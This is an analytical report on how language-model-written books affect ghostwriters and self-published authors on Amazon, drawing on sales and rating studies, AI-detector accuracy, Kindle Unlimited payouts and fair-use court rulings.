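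Ghostwriters sell the most expensive kind of contract writing. Publishers Weekly's *Ghostwriter Survey Finds Manuscripts Fetch High Fees* covers a survey of 269 ghostwriters and collaborators, a quarter of whom had charged at least $100,000 for their latest nonfiction manuscript. A client could save a great deal by using a model instead, but the fee also pays for long interviews, deciding which of the client's stories belong in the book, and making the result sound like the client. One ghostwriter kept the client but used AI for part of the job, telling Bernoff of uploading more than ten hours of interview transcripts and having AI help with the outline and with matching the client's tone.

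The parts of a ghostwriter's job that a client can order separately look more vulnerable. Half of the ghostwriters in the Publishers Weekly article had charged $10,000 to $20,000 for their latest book proposal, the document an author uses to sell a nonfiction book to a publisher. Another ghostwriter in Bernoff's survey expected clients to generate proposals with AI instead of paying $10,000 for them. This is one person's opinion, but it is plausible because a proposal is much shorter than a book and follows a fairly standard format.

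### Ghostwritten novels

Novelists might be safer than copywriters because fiction is hard for a model to write well, or because readers look for a particular author's name. Most novelists have both advantages, but a ghostwriter of romance novels has only the difficulty of fiction as protection, because the client's name or a pen name goes on the cover.

Some self-published romance authors buy a lot of ghostwriting. The romance novelist Coral Hart says that Amazon's algorithm favours authors who release a book at least once a month, in a Guardian article quoted in Slashdot's *AI-Generated Books Confront Publishing Industry With Big Questions* (2026). Hart knows of authors who hire more than a dozen ghostwriters to keep up. Publishing platforms also use ghostwriters. According to Griffith Review's *A race to the bottom?*, the reading app Galatea gave the sequels to a successful romance to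 ghostwriters, who delivered complete manuscripts within weeks.

Hart uses a model instead, and has produced 370 novels with it since 2025. If a ghostwriter needs four weeks per novel, about fifteen would have had to work without a break to write that many by mid-November 2026. Hart might never have hired fifteen people, so this isn't a count of lost jobs, but it suggests that one author with a model can now publish as much as an author with a large team.

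An author who already pays ghostwriters has a strong financial reason to switch to a language model, even if the books get worse. Suppose, with invented figures, that a ghostwriter charges $2,000 for a short romance that earns $2,500, leaving the author $500. If a machine draft and some editing cost $300, the author makes the same $500 from a book that earns only $800. The machine-written book could therefore earn up to 68% less without leaving the author worse off.

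Hart argues that quality still matters because a book that readers quickly abandon earns very little in Kindle Unlimited. On these figures, that sets a fairly low minimum standard. Repeated disappointments could also drive readers away from an author's other books, which would raise the standard for authors who have a following. Hart teaches courses on writing books with AI, and so has an interest in making the method look attractive.

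In the job posts that Teutloff and colleagues studied, demand for commissioned fiction had not fallen significantly by September 2023. Working in fiction seems to have protected these ghostwriters at first, probably because the models of that time lost track of long plots. Hart's output is evidence that this protection has weakened, at least for romance sold by subscription. It is unknown how many ghostwriters have lost work as a result. The Guardian's evidence is largely one author's account, and neither survey treats fiction ghostwriters as a separate group.

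Readers' loyalty to the name on a cover benefits whoever owns the name, not the ghostwriter. An author can replace all the ghostwriters behind a pen name, and readers would notice no difference on the book's page. The name doesn't have to belong to a real person with a reputation, either. Hart's novels came out under 21 pen names, which suggests that some romance readers choose a book by its genre, cover or Amazon ranking and don't much care who wrote it.

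Even novelists who publish under their own names may not control the sequels to their books. Manjari Sharma wrote the romance *Keily*, which Galatea turned into a series, but the contract let the company commission the sequels with little need for Sharma's consent. Galatea used human ghostwriters, but a company with the same rights could now use a language model instead, and both the original author and the ghostwriters would lose the work.

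## Self-published ebooks: how many more appear, who makes them and what readers gain

Authors who publish their own books avoid contracts like the one for *Keily*, because they keep the rights and decide who writes the sequels. Many sell through Kindle Direct Publishing (KDP), Amazon's self-publishing service. No agent or editor selects the books, and Breed explains in *Publishing on KDP, step by step* that the service is free. The main obstacle to selling a novel there used to be the months it took to write one. Language models can cut most of that time, which leaves Amazon's rules as the main limit on how many books one person can publish.

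### Amazon's upload limit and private disclosure rule

In September 2023 Amazon cut the number of new titles a user could add to three a day, which still allowed more than a thousand a year. According to Publishers Weekly's *KDP Will Limit Daily Number of New Titles*, Amazon had not yet seen a spike in publishing and wanted to protect against abuse. Holloway (2026) reports in *Amazon Cuts KDP Weekly Upload Limit* that Amazon set a limit of ten titles in 2025 and lowered it to two per format per week on 21 September 2026. People who regularly create many titles can still ask for an exception, according to Amazon KDP's *Create a Book*.

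A limit of two ebooks a week allows each person 104 a year, which will restrain the largest producers but not the total. About 35,000 people publishing at the limit could add 300,000 ebooks a month. The rival store Kobo is much stricter. Holloway reports that it rejected 45% of the titles people tried to upload.

Amazon also requires publishers to tell it about AI content. The Bookseller's *Amazon revises KDP guidelines to compel disclosure of AI content* dates the rule to 6 September 2023. Amazon KDP's *Content Guidelines* define a text as AI-generated if an AI tool created it, even if the author then edited it heavily. If the author wrote the text and used AI only to suggest ideas or to edit it, even every sentence, it counts as AI-assisted and the author need not report it. So two books may read much alike, yet Amazon requires disclosure only for the one that an AI tool drafted.

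Amazon keeps self-publishers' answers about AI use to itself, so shoppers don't see them, as the economists Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) point out in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*. Amazon hasn't tightened its AI disclosure rule either. Entangled Text's *95 copies of Amazon's KDP AI rule show no change since 2023* (2026), a software company's study, compared the live page with 94 archived copies and found the same wording in all of them.

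Some publishers voluntarily tell readers that they use AI. Future Fiction Press, which publishes only AI-generated novels, puts a disclaimer on its Amazon pages. Its co-founder Elizabeth Ann West doesn't think this helps sales. The Decoder's *Human writers face an impossible race against chatbots that finish a book* quotes her as saying, "If you hide that there's A.I., it sells just fine."

### How 250 copies a book can pay

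An author can make money from books that hardly sell by publishing many of them, as the romance novelist Coral Hart did. According to *The New Fabio Is Claude* (2026), a New York Times article, Hart used to release 10 to 12 books a year under five pen names, besides ghostwriting, but produced more than 200 in 2025. Futurism reports that these sold around 50,000 copies in total and earned a six-figure sum.

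That is about 250 copies per book. If the six-figure total was $100,000, each book earned about $500. At 12 books a year, Hart would have needed more than $8,300 from each to earn the same. Publishing 200 books a year leaves less than two days for each, so $500 a book comes to about $275 a day before costs. Few novelists could live on a book that sells 250 copies, but Hart can by publishing enough of them.

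Hart supplied these figures, and outsiders can't verify them because, according to The Decoder, Hart conceals the use of AI under the current pen names. Aftermath reports that most of Hart's books on the review site Goodreads have one or two stars. Amazon's new limit would cut Hart's output roughly in half unless Hart gets an exception.

Besides sales, authors can earn from Kindle Unlimited. According to *Kindle+ for Authors* (Caron, 2026), Amazon renamed the service Kindle+ in October 2026 and added audiobooks, which it pays for from the same fund as pages read.

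### From 100,000 to 300,000 new ebooks a month

To measure how much the market has changed, Reimers and Waldfogel searched Amazon for English-language ebooks by category and publication month and recorded the number of results it reported. New releases held steady at around 100,000 a month from 2020 to mid-2022 and passed 300,000 a month in late 2025.

They then built two datasets. The first is a random sample of 331,360 of the ten million ebooks released between 2020 and 2025, with about 160 a month from each of Amazon's 30 categories. Because small categories contribute as many books as large ones, they weighted the results to match the whole market. The second contains all 479,650 books released between 2008 and 2025 in eight narrow subcategories, such as romantasy, women sleuths and US travel, and lets them follow individual authors over time.

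To see how much of the growth came from AI, they ran an AI detector on previews of 48,193 books from the first dataset. The last column of this table is calculated from their figures:

| Year | New ebooks | Share with detected AI | Ebooks without detected AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.29 million | close to 0 | 1.29 million |
| 2023 | 1.76 million | 23% | 1.35 million |
| 2024 | 1.84 million | 34% | 1.22 million |
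| 2025 | 3.08 million | 53% | 1.45 million |

Books with detected AI account for about 91% of the growth between 2022 and 2025. Books without it grew by 13%.

Most of the fastest growth was in nonfiction. Between the busiest months of 2022 and 2025, releases grew ninefold in travel, sevenfold in sports and outdoors, and fivefold in self-help. Romance tripled, while literature and fiction grew by only 30%. Fiction categories also had some of the lowest AI shares. People buy travel guides for much the same reason they open web articles, and this kind of nonfiction, like web articles, seems to attract machine writing.

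Parenting books are an exception. Releases in that category didn't grow, yet the detector found AI in a larger share of them than in most other categories. Peak months are a crude measure, but AI books seem to have replaced human-written ones there instead of adding to them.

The surge has happened largely on Amazon. The number of new ISBNs, the codes publishers and bookshops use to identify books, fell from 2.74 million in 2023 to 2.37 million in 2024, but many self-publishers don't get ISBNs for their books.

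### How far to trust the detector

Developers train an AI detector on many texts by people and many by language models until it can tell them apart by patterns in the wording. It can still wrongly flag a person's writing as a model's (a false positive) or miss text that a model wrote (a false negative).

Reimers and Waldfogel used a commercial detector, Pangram, whose maker supported their use of it. They counted a book as AI unless Pangram classified its preview as fully human-written. This rule made little difference, because only about 5% of books got a mixed result. As evidence of Pangram's accuracy, they cite a 2025 comparison of several detectors by the economists Jabarian and Imas. It found Pangram nearly perfect on medium and long passages, even on text altered by software meant to disguise it.

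Their own data are a good test of false positives. They checked 9,923 books published between 2020 and 2022, almost all before ChatGPT existed, and Pangram detected AI in hardly any of them. They also calculated what the AI share would be if all growth since 2022 came from AI. Based on the yearly totals, it would be 27% in 2023, 30% in 2024 and 58% in 2025, fairly close to the 23%, 34% and 53% that Pangram detected.

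False negatives are harder to rule out. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of Amazon reviews, warns that the accuracy of detectors varies sharply with how someone produced the text. Suppose Pangram flags 1% of human-written books and misses 10% of AI books. The true AI share in 2025 would then be

$$\frac{0.527-0.01}{0.90-0.01}\approx0.58$$

or 58% instead of 53%, which hardly changes the picture. A bigger concern is which books it misses. Authors who thoroughly rewrite a machine draft are the most likely to escape detection, and their books are probably better than most AI books. If so, the study counts some of the most successful AI books as human, and AI books look less popular than they are.

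Reimers and Waldfogel checked only 1,000 words of preview text, which is little more than 1% of an 80,000-word novel. If an author wrote the opening and a model wrote the rest, the book would count as human-written. The same sample covers more of a short travel guide, so the low AI shares in fiction may partly reflect the length of novels.

Chakrabarty and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, avoided this problem by running a detector on the full text of 14,419 self-published genre novels. They needed the detector to sort the novels because none disclosed whether it contained AI text.

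The longer a text is, the more likely a detector is to wrongly flag some part of it. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of 1,000-word passages, and its errors are independent, an entirely human novel of 80 passages has a 55% chance of containing at least one flagged passage (1 − 0.99^80 ≈ 0.55). It therefore makes sense to require more than one flagged passage before classing a novel as AI-written. Chakrabarty and colleagues counted a novel as having substantial AI text only if the detector found it in more than a quarter of the book.

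### Less use on average, more books of middling popularity

Amazon doesn't publish sales figures, so Reimers and Waldfogel used the number of customer ratings to measure how much people use a book. They checked this measure against the data firm Bookstat's sales estimates for ebooks from 2017 to 2020. The correlation between ratings and sales, both in logarithms, was nearly 0.4 a month after publication and reached 0.6 after about seven months. At 0.6, ratings account for 36% of the variation in log sales. Ratings are therefore adequate for comparing averages over thousands of books, but poor for judging any one title.

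Older books have had more time to collect ratings. To correct for this, Reimers and Waldfogel measured how fast a book's ratings grow at each age and estimated how many each book would have after six years. For a book from late 2025, that estimate is based on about four months of data.

More than half of the books in the sample had no ratings. Books with detected AI averaged 6 ratings and the others averaged 83, but much of that gap arises because the others include older books and a few bestsellers. Among books from the same category and month, the typical AI book had 61% fewer ratings. Its star rating was also about 0.2 lower and its sales rank was worse, so the gap doesn't arise only because readers of AI books leave fewer ratings.

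Readers used books made without AI about as much as before, but average use across all new books fell because AI books made up a larger share of them. At the same time, the number of moderately used books rose.

A category gets 1,000 new books a month. They average 20 ratings each, and the hundredth-most-used has 50. Then 2,000 AI books a month join them, averaging 5 ratings each. The overall average falls by half:

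$$\frac{1000\times20+2000\times5}{3000}=10$$

But if 40 of the AI books get more than 50 ratings, the old hundredth-best book drops to 140th, and the new hundredth-best has more than 50 ratings. Readers who look only at the top hundred see a slightly better selection, even though the average book is worse and no human author has improved.

Publishing more books doesn't necessarily make the very best ones better if average quality falls. In an illustration, Reimers and Waldfogel compare 200,000 books whose quality follows a bell curve with a million books whose average is half a standard deviation lower. They have the 200th-best book improving, but on those numbers it should get slightly worse, falling from 3.09 to 3.04 standard deviations above the old average. Only books ranked about 700th or lower should improve. Outstanding books are so rare on a bell curve that lowering the average can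 outweigh having five times as many books.

The actual data show a similar pattern. In categories and months with more releases, the 200 most-used new books were no more popular than before, but lower-ranked books were. Below about 600th place, a doubling of releases was associated with roughly 2.3 times as much use for a book at the same rank.

Real books may not follow a bell curve. In Benzell and Fradkin's *The Economics of Book Slop*, a podcast about the paper's January draft, Fradkin suggests that AI could make it easier to write a good enough book but produce fewer great ones, because the books become more alike. Benzell, also an economist, suspects that human writers produce extreme successes that models don't. Neither has data on this, but the lack of any gain among the top 200 fits both ideas.

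### New authors use AI most, and established authors publish more

The second dataset helps explain why AI books do worse. Reimers and Waldfogel ran the detector on 9,120 books from its eight subcategories. More than 40% of books by authors who first published after 2022 contained AI-generated text, compared with about 10% of books by authors who had published before then. The share was lower still for established authors whose earlier books had done well.

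Many more authors use AI than these figures show. In an April 2025 survey of 1,229 authors that Reimers and Waldfogel cite, 45% used it in their work, and most had been publishing since 2023 or earlier. Much of that use must be for plotting, research or marketing, which leaves no AI-written text in the book for a detector to find.

In 2025, AI books in these subcategories had 78% fewer ratings than other books. But less successful authors are more likely to use AI, and their books might have sold poorly without it. When Reimers and Waldfogel compared books by the same author, the AI books had only 29% fewer ratings, so most of the gap comes from who uses AI. Even the 29% may not be an effect of AI, because authors may use it mainly for the books they care about least.

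Reimers and Waldfogel also think that AI books are improving. Across all authors, the gap shrank from 89% in 2023 to 78% in 2025, a change too large to put down to chance. For the same author, it shrank from 35% to 29%, which they attribute to better models. But the margins of error on those two figures are so wide that the difference could easily be chance, and it nearly vanishes once they account for how many AI books the author had already released. Their data are better evidence that more capable authors have started using AI than that AI now writes better books for authors who already used it.

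Authors who were active before ChatGPT are still publishing. Reimers and Waldfogel tracked those whose first book appeared between 2010 and 2022 and adjusted for how output changes over a career. Output held steady from 2020 to mid-2023 and then rose from 2024. The current version of the paper, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026), adds that these authors' output without AI was stable, so their additional books seem to be mostly ones that contain AI text.

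This differs from the pattern for images. Reimers and Waldfogel cite studies of a stock image marketplace and of online anime-style art, in which human creators produced less after image generators arrived. Novelists may be more persistent, or it may be too early to see them give up, because a book published in 2025 may have been started years earlier.

The total can also stay stable while some authors quit, if others publish more. Nor does it measure income, and an author whose books each earn less might well respond by writing more of them.

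### The gain to readers shrinks from version to version

Economists measure how much buyers benefit from a market by consumer surplus, the difference between the most they would have paid for something and what they paid. Reimers and Waldfogel currently say that AI books have raised readers' surplus "only modestly". Their first estimate, in the January 2026 draft, was much larger, with language models eventually able to raise the surplus from books by a quarter to a half.

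The researchers mainly changed what they compare. In January they hadn't yet identified which books contained AI, so they compared books from the AI period with earlier ones. That method attributes every change in publishing since 2022 to AI, and their estimate described a future steady state, not any actual year. NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026) gives smaller results from another comparison of the two periods. Surplus would have fallen by 13% if the quality of books had dropped and their number had stayed the same. With the actual growth in releases, it rose by about 5%, and with a full tripling it would rise by about 10%.

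Reimers and Waldfogel narrowed their question for the May revision, using the detector to estimate how much AI books added to the surplus readers gained from each year's new books. The increase was 0.44% in 2023, 3.26% in 2024 and 7.23% in 2025. The current abstract no longer gives a percentage.

To get these figures they used a nested logit model, which infers how much people value each option from how often they choose it. It has a parameter, *σ*, between 0 and 1. The closer *σ* is to 1, the more readily readers who can't get one book pick another instead of doing something else. New books take up a small part of what people could do with their time and money, so the model reduces approximately to

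$$\frac{\text{surplus with AI books}}{\text{surplus without them}}\approx\left(\frac{\text{use of all new books}}{\text{use of new books without AI}}\right)^{1-\sigma}$$

Reimers and Waldfogel set *σ* at 0.443. With that value, a gain of 7.23% means that the ratio on the right is about 1.134, so AI books received roughly 12% of all use of 2025's new books, though they made up 53% of the titles. In 2023 they made up 23% of the titles and received less than 1% of the use. The gain is small because AI books receive a small share of use, and it has grown fast because that share has risen quickly.

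The gain depends on *σ*. For 2025 it would be 9.8% at a *σ* of 0.25 and 3.2% at 0.75, because books that are close substitutes for one another add less. These percentages cover only books released that year. Readers can also choose older books, so the gain must be smaller as a share of everything they get from reading.

The model also assumes that bad books do readers no harm, so a longer list can only be better, even if someone has to scroll past thirty machine-written travel guides to find a good one. The economics blog Conversable Economist accepts that society gains modestly, provided people can easily ignore the poor books. The model doesn't account for readers who don't know what they are buying. If someone enjoys a novel but would have refused it had Amazon disclosed that a language model wrote it, the purchase still counts as a gain.

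The calculation also implies a loss for human authors, which Reimers and Waldfogel don't discuss. With *σ* at 0.443, some readers of AI books would otherwise have read a new book by a person. By this calculation, the use of human-written books in 2025 is about 5% lower than it would have been without AI books (1.134^−0.443 ≈ 0.946). That 5% depends on the value they chose for *σ*, which comes from their 2021 study of book reviews. Measuring the real loss requires sales data on human-written books that faced different amounts of competition from AI.

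## Self-published novels: whether machine-written books take sales from human authors

*Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, the July 2026 study by Chakrabarty, Liu, Ginsburg and Dhillon, uses the kind of sales data that Reimers and Waldfogel lacked. One of the five largest publishers gave the researchers daily records of copies sold, prices and sales ranks for about 500,000 Amazon ebooks, which account for at least 95% of the copies sold there. Their final random sample contained 14,419 self-published genre novels released between January 2023 and March 2026, and they followed the novels' sales until late June 2026.

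Their AI detector found no AI text in 63% of the novels (the human-written ones, as far as the detector can tell). It flagged up to a quarter of the text in another 17% and more than a quarter in the remaining 20% (the AI novels).

Nearly all of these books sell. The researchers left out any title that had never reached Amazon's top 1.5 million, and the median novel released in 2025 brought in $5,235 in its first 90 days on sale. The cutoff excludes much of the output of people like Bill Johns, who has published 445 books written by ChatGPT, some of which have never sold a copy, according to Krass in *AI-Assisted Writing*. The cutoff is probably one reason the AI share is so far below the 53% that Reimers and Waldfogel detected among all new ebooks in 2025.

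### How well AI novels sell

AI novels made up 20% of the titles but only 12.1% of the copies sold by the ninetieth day after release. They made up about 10% of the best-selling 5% of titles. If the cutoff for an AI novel is half AI text instead of a quarter, they are 15% of titles and 7.9% of sales, so the result doesn't depend much on the cutoff. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘They’re likely to get squeezed’*, reports that nearly 1,000 of the novels were more than 90% AI text.

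By spring 2026, AI novels accounted for 20% of all copies sold in the sample. The 12.1% figure is lower because it pools more than three years of launches, including the early years, when AI novels did much worse. The study's yearly averages imply that AI novels took about 4% of launch revenue among novels released in 2023 and 19% among those released in 2025. Between those years, the number of AI novels grew and the average one's launch revenue doubled.

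The 20% isn't their share of all fiction sales, because the sample contains almost no books from established publishers and nothing released before 2023. Sales of older novels, such as Agatha Christie's, aren't counted.

A few AI novels earned a great deal. The most successful sold 80,431 copies in its first year and took in $643,000, and one pen name took in $1.7 million from eight titles, both before Amazon's share. By comparison, the romance novelist Coral Hart sold about 250 copies per book. Some AI novels are therefore attracting many readers individually, whereas "dilution" usually suggests a mass of weak books that together use up readers' attention.

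### Growth that comes from the sample itself

In the study's most quoted result, the number of novels selling each quarter grew 19.2-fold between early 2023 and early 2026, while quarterly revenue grew only 8.9-fold. Revenue per selling novel therefore fell by 54% (8.9/19.2 ≈ 0.46). Rogelberg presents these multiples as a sign that each book now earns less.

They are poor evidence for that. The sample holds only books released since January 2023, so in the first quarter it contains one quarter's releases, and every later quarter adds more. Imagine a market in which nothing changes. Each quarter brings 100 new novels, and each novel earns $10,000 in its first quarter and half as much in every quarter after that. By the thirteenth quarter, which corresponds to early 2026, 1,300 novels are selling, 13 times as many as at the start. Revenue has only doubled:

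$$100\times\$10{,}000\times\left(1+\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{4}+\dots+\frac{1}{2^{12}}\right)\approx\$2{,}000{,}000$$

Revenue per selling novel has fallen by 85%, although every new novel earns exactly what earlier ones did. The average drops because the market fills up with old books that sell a few copies a month. A fall of 54% could therefore happen with severe dilution or without any.

### What a novel earns in its first ninety days

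Chakrabarty and colleagues also make a much better comparison. They count each novel's revenue from pre-orders and the first 90 days after release, so a 2025 book has had as long to sell as a 2023 book. The table shows the average revenue for novels that sold at least one copy.

| Year of release | Human-written | Up to a quarter AI text | AI novels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $23,877 | $16,911 | $5,776 |
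| 2024 | $24,316 | $20,182 | $11,135 |
| 2025 | $19,739 | $19,218 | $11,576 |

Human-written novels earned 17% less on average in 2025 than in 2023. The average excludes novels identified as AI-written, so their low earnings can't have lowered it. Undetected AI novels could explain the whole drop only if they made up at least 17% of the novels counted as human-written in 2025, and the share would have to be higher if they earned anything.

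The actual fall may be somewhat larger than 17%, because the dollar amounts appear not to be adjusted for inflation. The sales records also start on 1 January 2023, so they miss earlier pre-orders for novels published that winter.

The typical human-written novel lost much less. Median launch revenue fell by only 4.6%, from $6,640 to $6,334, so most of the loss fell on books that sell well. A handful of hits doesn't explain the whole loss, since average revenue still falls by 16% when the researchers limit the influence of the most extreme 1% at each end. The judge in the Meta case had expected AI books to hurt unknown authors most. That could still be true, since a little-known author can self-publish a novel that earns $50,000, but these figures suggest that the harm isn't concentrated among the books that sell least.

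Human-written novels sold 27% fewer copies each, while the average price per copy rose by 14%, from $4.52 to $5.14. Chakrabarty and colleagues conclude that demand fell and there was no price war. Higher prices could have caused some of the drop, but to explain all of it, sales would have to fall by about 2.5% for every 1% increase in price. One novel's sales might fall that much if its rivals stayed cheap, but prices rose by about as much across the whole sample, so readers couldn't easily avoid the increase by choosing a different book.

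### Genres with more AI and less

If AI novels are the cause, human-written novels should lose the most sales in the genres where AI novels are most successful. The researchers measured that success by ranking the sampled novels in each genre every week and recording which ones held the top 25 places. These rankings differ from Amazon's bestseller lists, which also include thousands of books outside the sample. The table combines two of the study's results.

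| Genre | AI novels' share of top-25 places, early 2026 | Launch revenue per human-written novel, 2023 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Mystery, thriller and crime | 34% | −37% |
| Crime and suspense romance | 24% | −35% |
| General and contemporary fiction | 22% | −38% |
| Fantasy, paranormal and other speculative romance | 20% | −36% |
| General romance | 16% | −8% |
| Science fiction and dystopian | 16% | −4% |
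| Sports romance | 13% | −19% |
| Fantasy, supernatural and horror | 6% | +35% |

Launch revenue from human-written novels fell by more than a third in the four genres where AI novels held at least a fifth of the top places. It fell much less in the next three genres and rose 35% in fantasy and horror, where AI novels arrived last and were least common. This is the study's best evidence for dilution, since a general decline in self-publishing would not obviously have spared the one genre with few AI novels.

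Eight genres is a very small sample, however, and the causation could be reversed. If readers tired of human-written mysteries for some unrelated reason, AI novels would take more of the top places even without selling more copies.

Fantasy and horror may also have become more popular. The group includes LitRPG, fantasy in which characters gain levels and skills as in a video game, and a fashion for such books would raise the group's average even if the absence of AI had no effect. Fantasy romance, which the study puts in a different group, evidently didn't lift that group in the same way. The next year or two should help settle the matter. AI novels' share of the top places in fantasy and horror jumped to 22% in spring 2026, though that figure comes from an incomplete quarter and may not last. If the share stays that high and the dilution explanation is right, human-written fantasy should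 start to earn less.

The study also compares genres and months with different shares of AI novels. Human-written novels hold 88% of the top 25 places where AI novels make up 0.4% of the catalogue, and 63% where AI novels make up 25%. Human-written novels therefore lose about one percentage point of top places for each percentage point that AI novels gain in the catalogue. Random selection would produce roughly the same result, so this comparison adds less than it seems to.

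### What else could have lowered the average

Chakrabarty and colleagues describe their results as associations, and the yearly figures justify that caution. Average revenue rose for every group of novels in 2024, when AI novels were already multiplying. Something other than AI clearly affects revenue, and whatever raised it in 2024 could have lowered it in 2025. But a general slump should have reduced revenue for every group. Between 2024 and 2025, revenue fell 19% for human-written novels and 5% for novels with a little AI text, while it rose 4% for AI novels.

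The average earnings of human-written novels could also fall because successful authors start drafting with AI, which moves their books out of that group. Suppose that 100 human-written novels earn $24,000 on average, because ten earn $60,000 each and the other 90 earn $20,000 each. If the writers of those ten start to draft with AI, the human-written average falls by 17%, to $20,000, even though nobody has lost a sale.

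The average for all novels in the sample avoids this problem. It also fell, by 14%, but low-earning AI novels could have pulled it down. Reimers and Waldfogel found that successful established authors are among the least likely to use AI, which makes a shift on this scale unlikely, though a smaller shift could still explain part of the fall. Tracking the earnings of authors who never adopted AI would be a stronger test, but the study compares revenue by book.

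The earnings of AI novels suggest a rough limit on how much money they took from other novels. Among novels released in 2025, AI novels earned about 24 cents for every dollar the others earned. If all of that money would otherwise have gone to the other novels in proportion to their sales, the average human-written novel would have earned about $24,400, slightly more than in 2023. If only half would have, the average would have been about $22,100, and a little under half of the fall since 2023 would need another explanation.

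It seems more realistic to assume that half would have gone to the other novels, because some buyers would have chosen an older book or one from an established publisher, and others would have bought nothing. Under that assumption, AI novels reduce the launch revenue of human-written ones by about 11%. That is about twice the 5% loss implied by Reimers and Waldfogel's model, which covers every kind of ebook.

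Human authors could lose more sales than AI novels gain if AI novels also make human-written ones harder to find. Chakrabarty told Rogelberg that a novel by a little-known author might not appear among Amazon's related books because so many AI titles match the same search terms. A reader who can't find that novel may give up and watch television, and the lost sale won't show up in any AI author's revenue. The study has no data on search results or recommendations, so the size of this effect is unknown.

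### A fixed fund divided by pages read

Kindle Unlimited can make dilution worse than it is in an ordinary shop. Its authors share one fund, so as long as the fund is fixed, every page that subscribers read in an AI novel reduces what other authors are paid, even if they read it in addition to everything else. In an ordinary shop, someone who buys an AI novel may be spending money that would never have gone to another book, so the purchase may not reduce other authors' sales.

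In a hypothetical month, the fund is $50 million and subscribers read 10 billion pages, all by human authors. The rate is half a cent per page, so a novelist with 1.5 million pages read earns $7,500. AI novels then attract 2.5 billion page reads. If subscribers read all of these in addition to human-written pages, the total rises to 12.5 billion, the rate drops to 0.4 cents, and the novelist earns $6,000, which is 20% less, without losing any readers. If subscribers read the AI pages instead of human-written ones, the rate stays at half a cent, but human authors lose a quarter of their page reads, and the same novelist would earn about $5,625.

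Amazon can soften the loss by enlarging the fund, which it could afford if the extra books brought in subscribers. Fraud increases the loss, because pages turned by software draw on the fund as real reading does unless Amazon detects the fraud. In an early report on AI ebooks climbing the Kindle Unlimited charts, the Daily Dot wrote that their "readers" were probably bots.

Chakrabarty and colleagues found that human-written novels have a smaller lead over AI-written ones in genres where more books are available in Kindle Unlimited. The lead, measured as the human-written share of sales minus the AI share, was 8.5 percentage points smaller in genres with high availability than in genres with low availability. Measured by revenue, it was 8.4 points smaller.

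The comparison rests on six genres, because the researchers dropped those with middling availability, and the six differ in many other ways. The sales records also don't separate purchases from subscribers' borrowing or count pages, so the 8.5 points reflect which novels readers pick, not a falling rate per page. A likely explanation is that Kindle Unlimited subscribers pay nothing extra to try an unfamiliar author, so a known name matters less to them than to a reader about to spend five dollars.

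### Stock phrases in books that sell

The study's findings may also help explain why genre novels are easier to imitate than literary ones. The researchers looked for expressions of at least five words that occur in no more than five volumes on Google Books and nowhere in a very large snapshot of the web, such as "The question circled his mind like a vulture," from an AI novel. These expressions made up 41.6% of the text of the 200 highest-earning AI novels, 37.2% of the 200 highest-earning human-written ones, and 19.1% of 200 novels that had won or been nominated for major literary prizes.

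The measure doesn't show that anyone copied a particular book, and some of the matching volumes could themselves be machine-written. Human genre writers differ from prize-winning writers about four times as much as they differ from AI. By this measure, successful genre fiction was already close to what a model produces. That similarity suits readers who want more of what they already enjoy, but it makes genre novelists less distinctive and so less protected from AI competition.

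### Publishing as many books for less money

Reimers and Waldfogel found that authors who were active before ChatGPT still publish as much as they used to, but steady output doesn't guarantee steady income. An author who releases four novels a year at the 2023 average takes in about $95,500 from the launches, before Amazon's share. At the 2025 average, the same four novels take in about $79,000, so the author would have to publish 21% more books to make up the difference. Established authors may have published some of their extra books since 2024 to make up for lost income, and each extra book adds to the competition.

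According to The Week's *When bots write books*, the romance novelist Jess Michaels has published 117 novels since 1999 and had ten USA Today bestsellers, but sales have recently fallen so sharply that Michaels is considering giving up publishing. Michaels blames AI imitators, though the cause is hard to verify in any single case. Publication data can miss this kind of decline, because an author whose sales are falling still looks fully productive until the last book comes out.

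AI doesn't seem to have made established authors much faster, either. Chakrabarty and colleagues tracked 824 bylines from their first AI novel onwards. The 374 that already had a book in the sample released 0.31 sampled books a month both before and after that novel. The paper puts more emphasis on the 385 bylines that released more AI novels, three-quarters of which sped up. But choosing bylines because they kept publishing nearly guarantees that result, especially as many had no earlier book in the sample. More than half of the 824 bylines first appeared with an AI novel, so much of the new competition probably comes from newcomers or new pen names.

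Holloway's summary for the Alliance of Independent Authors, *What the Viral Study of AI in Self-Published Amazon Books*, calls the study's results alarming but "not (yet)" an existential crisis. Holloway suggests that loyalty to established authors may explain why AI novels sell less, but that this protection may weaken as readers find new "authors". The summary mistakes the study's multiples for percentages, reporting that titles grew by almost 20% and sales by less than 10%. This error matters little because the real multiples mostly reflect how the sample was built.

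Some readers rejected the study altogether after an article in The Atlantic used it to suggest that a popular romance novel was partly machine-written. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a site that follows AI copyright disputes, collected videos of them objecting to the reliance on a detector. Their objection is fair when one author is accused, because a single error can ruin a reputation, but a few errors among 14,419 novels would hardly change the averages.

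Economists have mostly studied what readers gain, and Reimers and Waldfogel found a modest benefit. Chakrabarty and colleagues accept that readers may be better off and say their evidence doesn't settle the net effect. Both results can hold, since a reader who happily switches to a cheaper thriller gains something, while the author they would otherwise have bought from loses a sale.

### Why dilution matters in court

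The size of that loss has become a legal question because AI companies trained their models on copyrighted books without permission. Their main defence in the United States is fair use, which allows some unlicensed copying. Courts weigh four factors, including the copying's effect on the market for the original work. In 2025 the US Copyright Office accepted dilution as a form of market harm. If judges agree, evidence that AI novels reduce sales of human-written ones could defeat the defence.

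In June 2025, two judges in the same California district ruled within two days of each other and disagreed about whether copyright law should consider sales that human authors lose to machine-written books. The Mass Law Blog reports that Judge William Alsup, in a case against Anthropic, likened training a model to teaching "schoolchildren to write well" and saw no displacement that concerns copyright law. Judge Vince Chhabria, who heard thirteen authors' case against Meta, rejected that comparison. He thought that machine-written books diluting the market could decide such cases, but Meta won because the authors had brought no evidence of it. The Authors Guild welcomed his reasoning and said that the authors had "made the wrong arguments".

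The law firm Troutman (2025) was more sceptical, writing that dilution has little precedent and that Chhabria appeared to have raised the issue without much prompting from the parties. *Market Dilution or Market Delusion* (2026), from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, objects to the principle of dilution under the subtitle "Competition Is Not Infringement".

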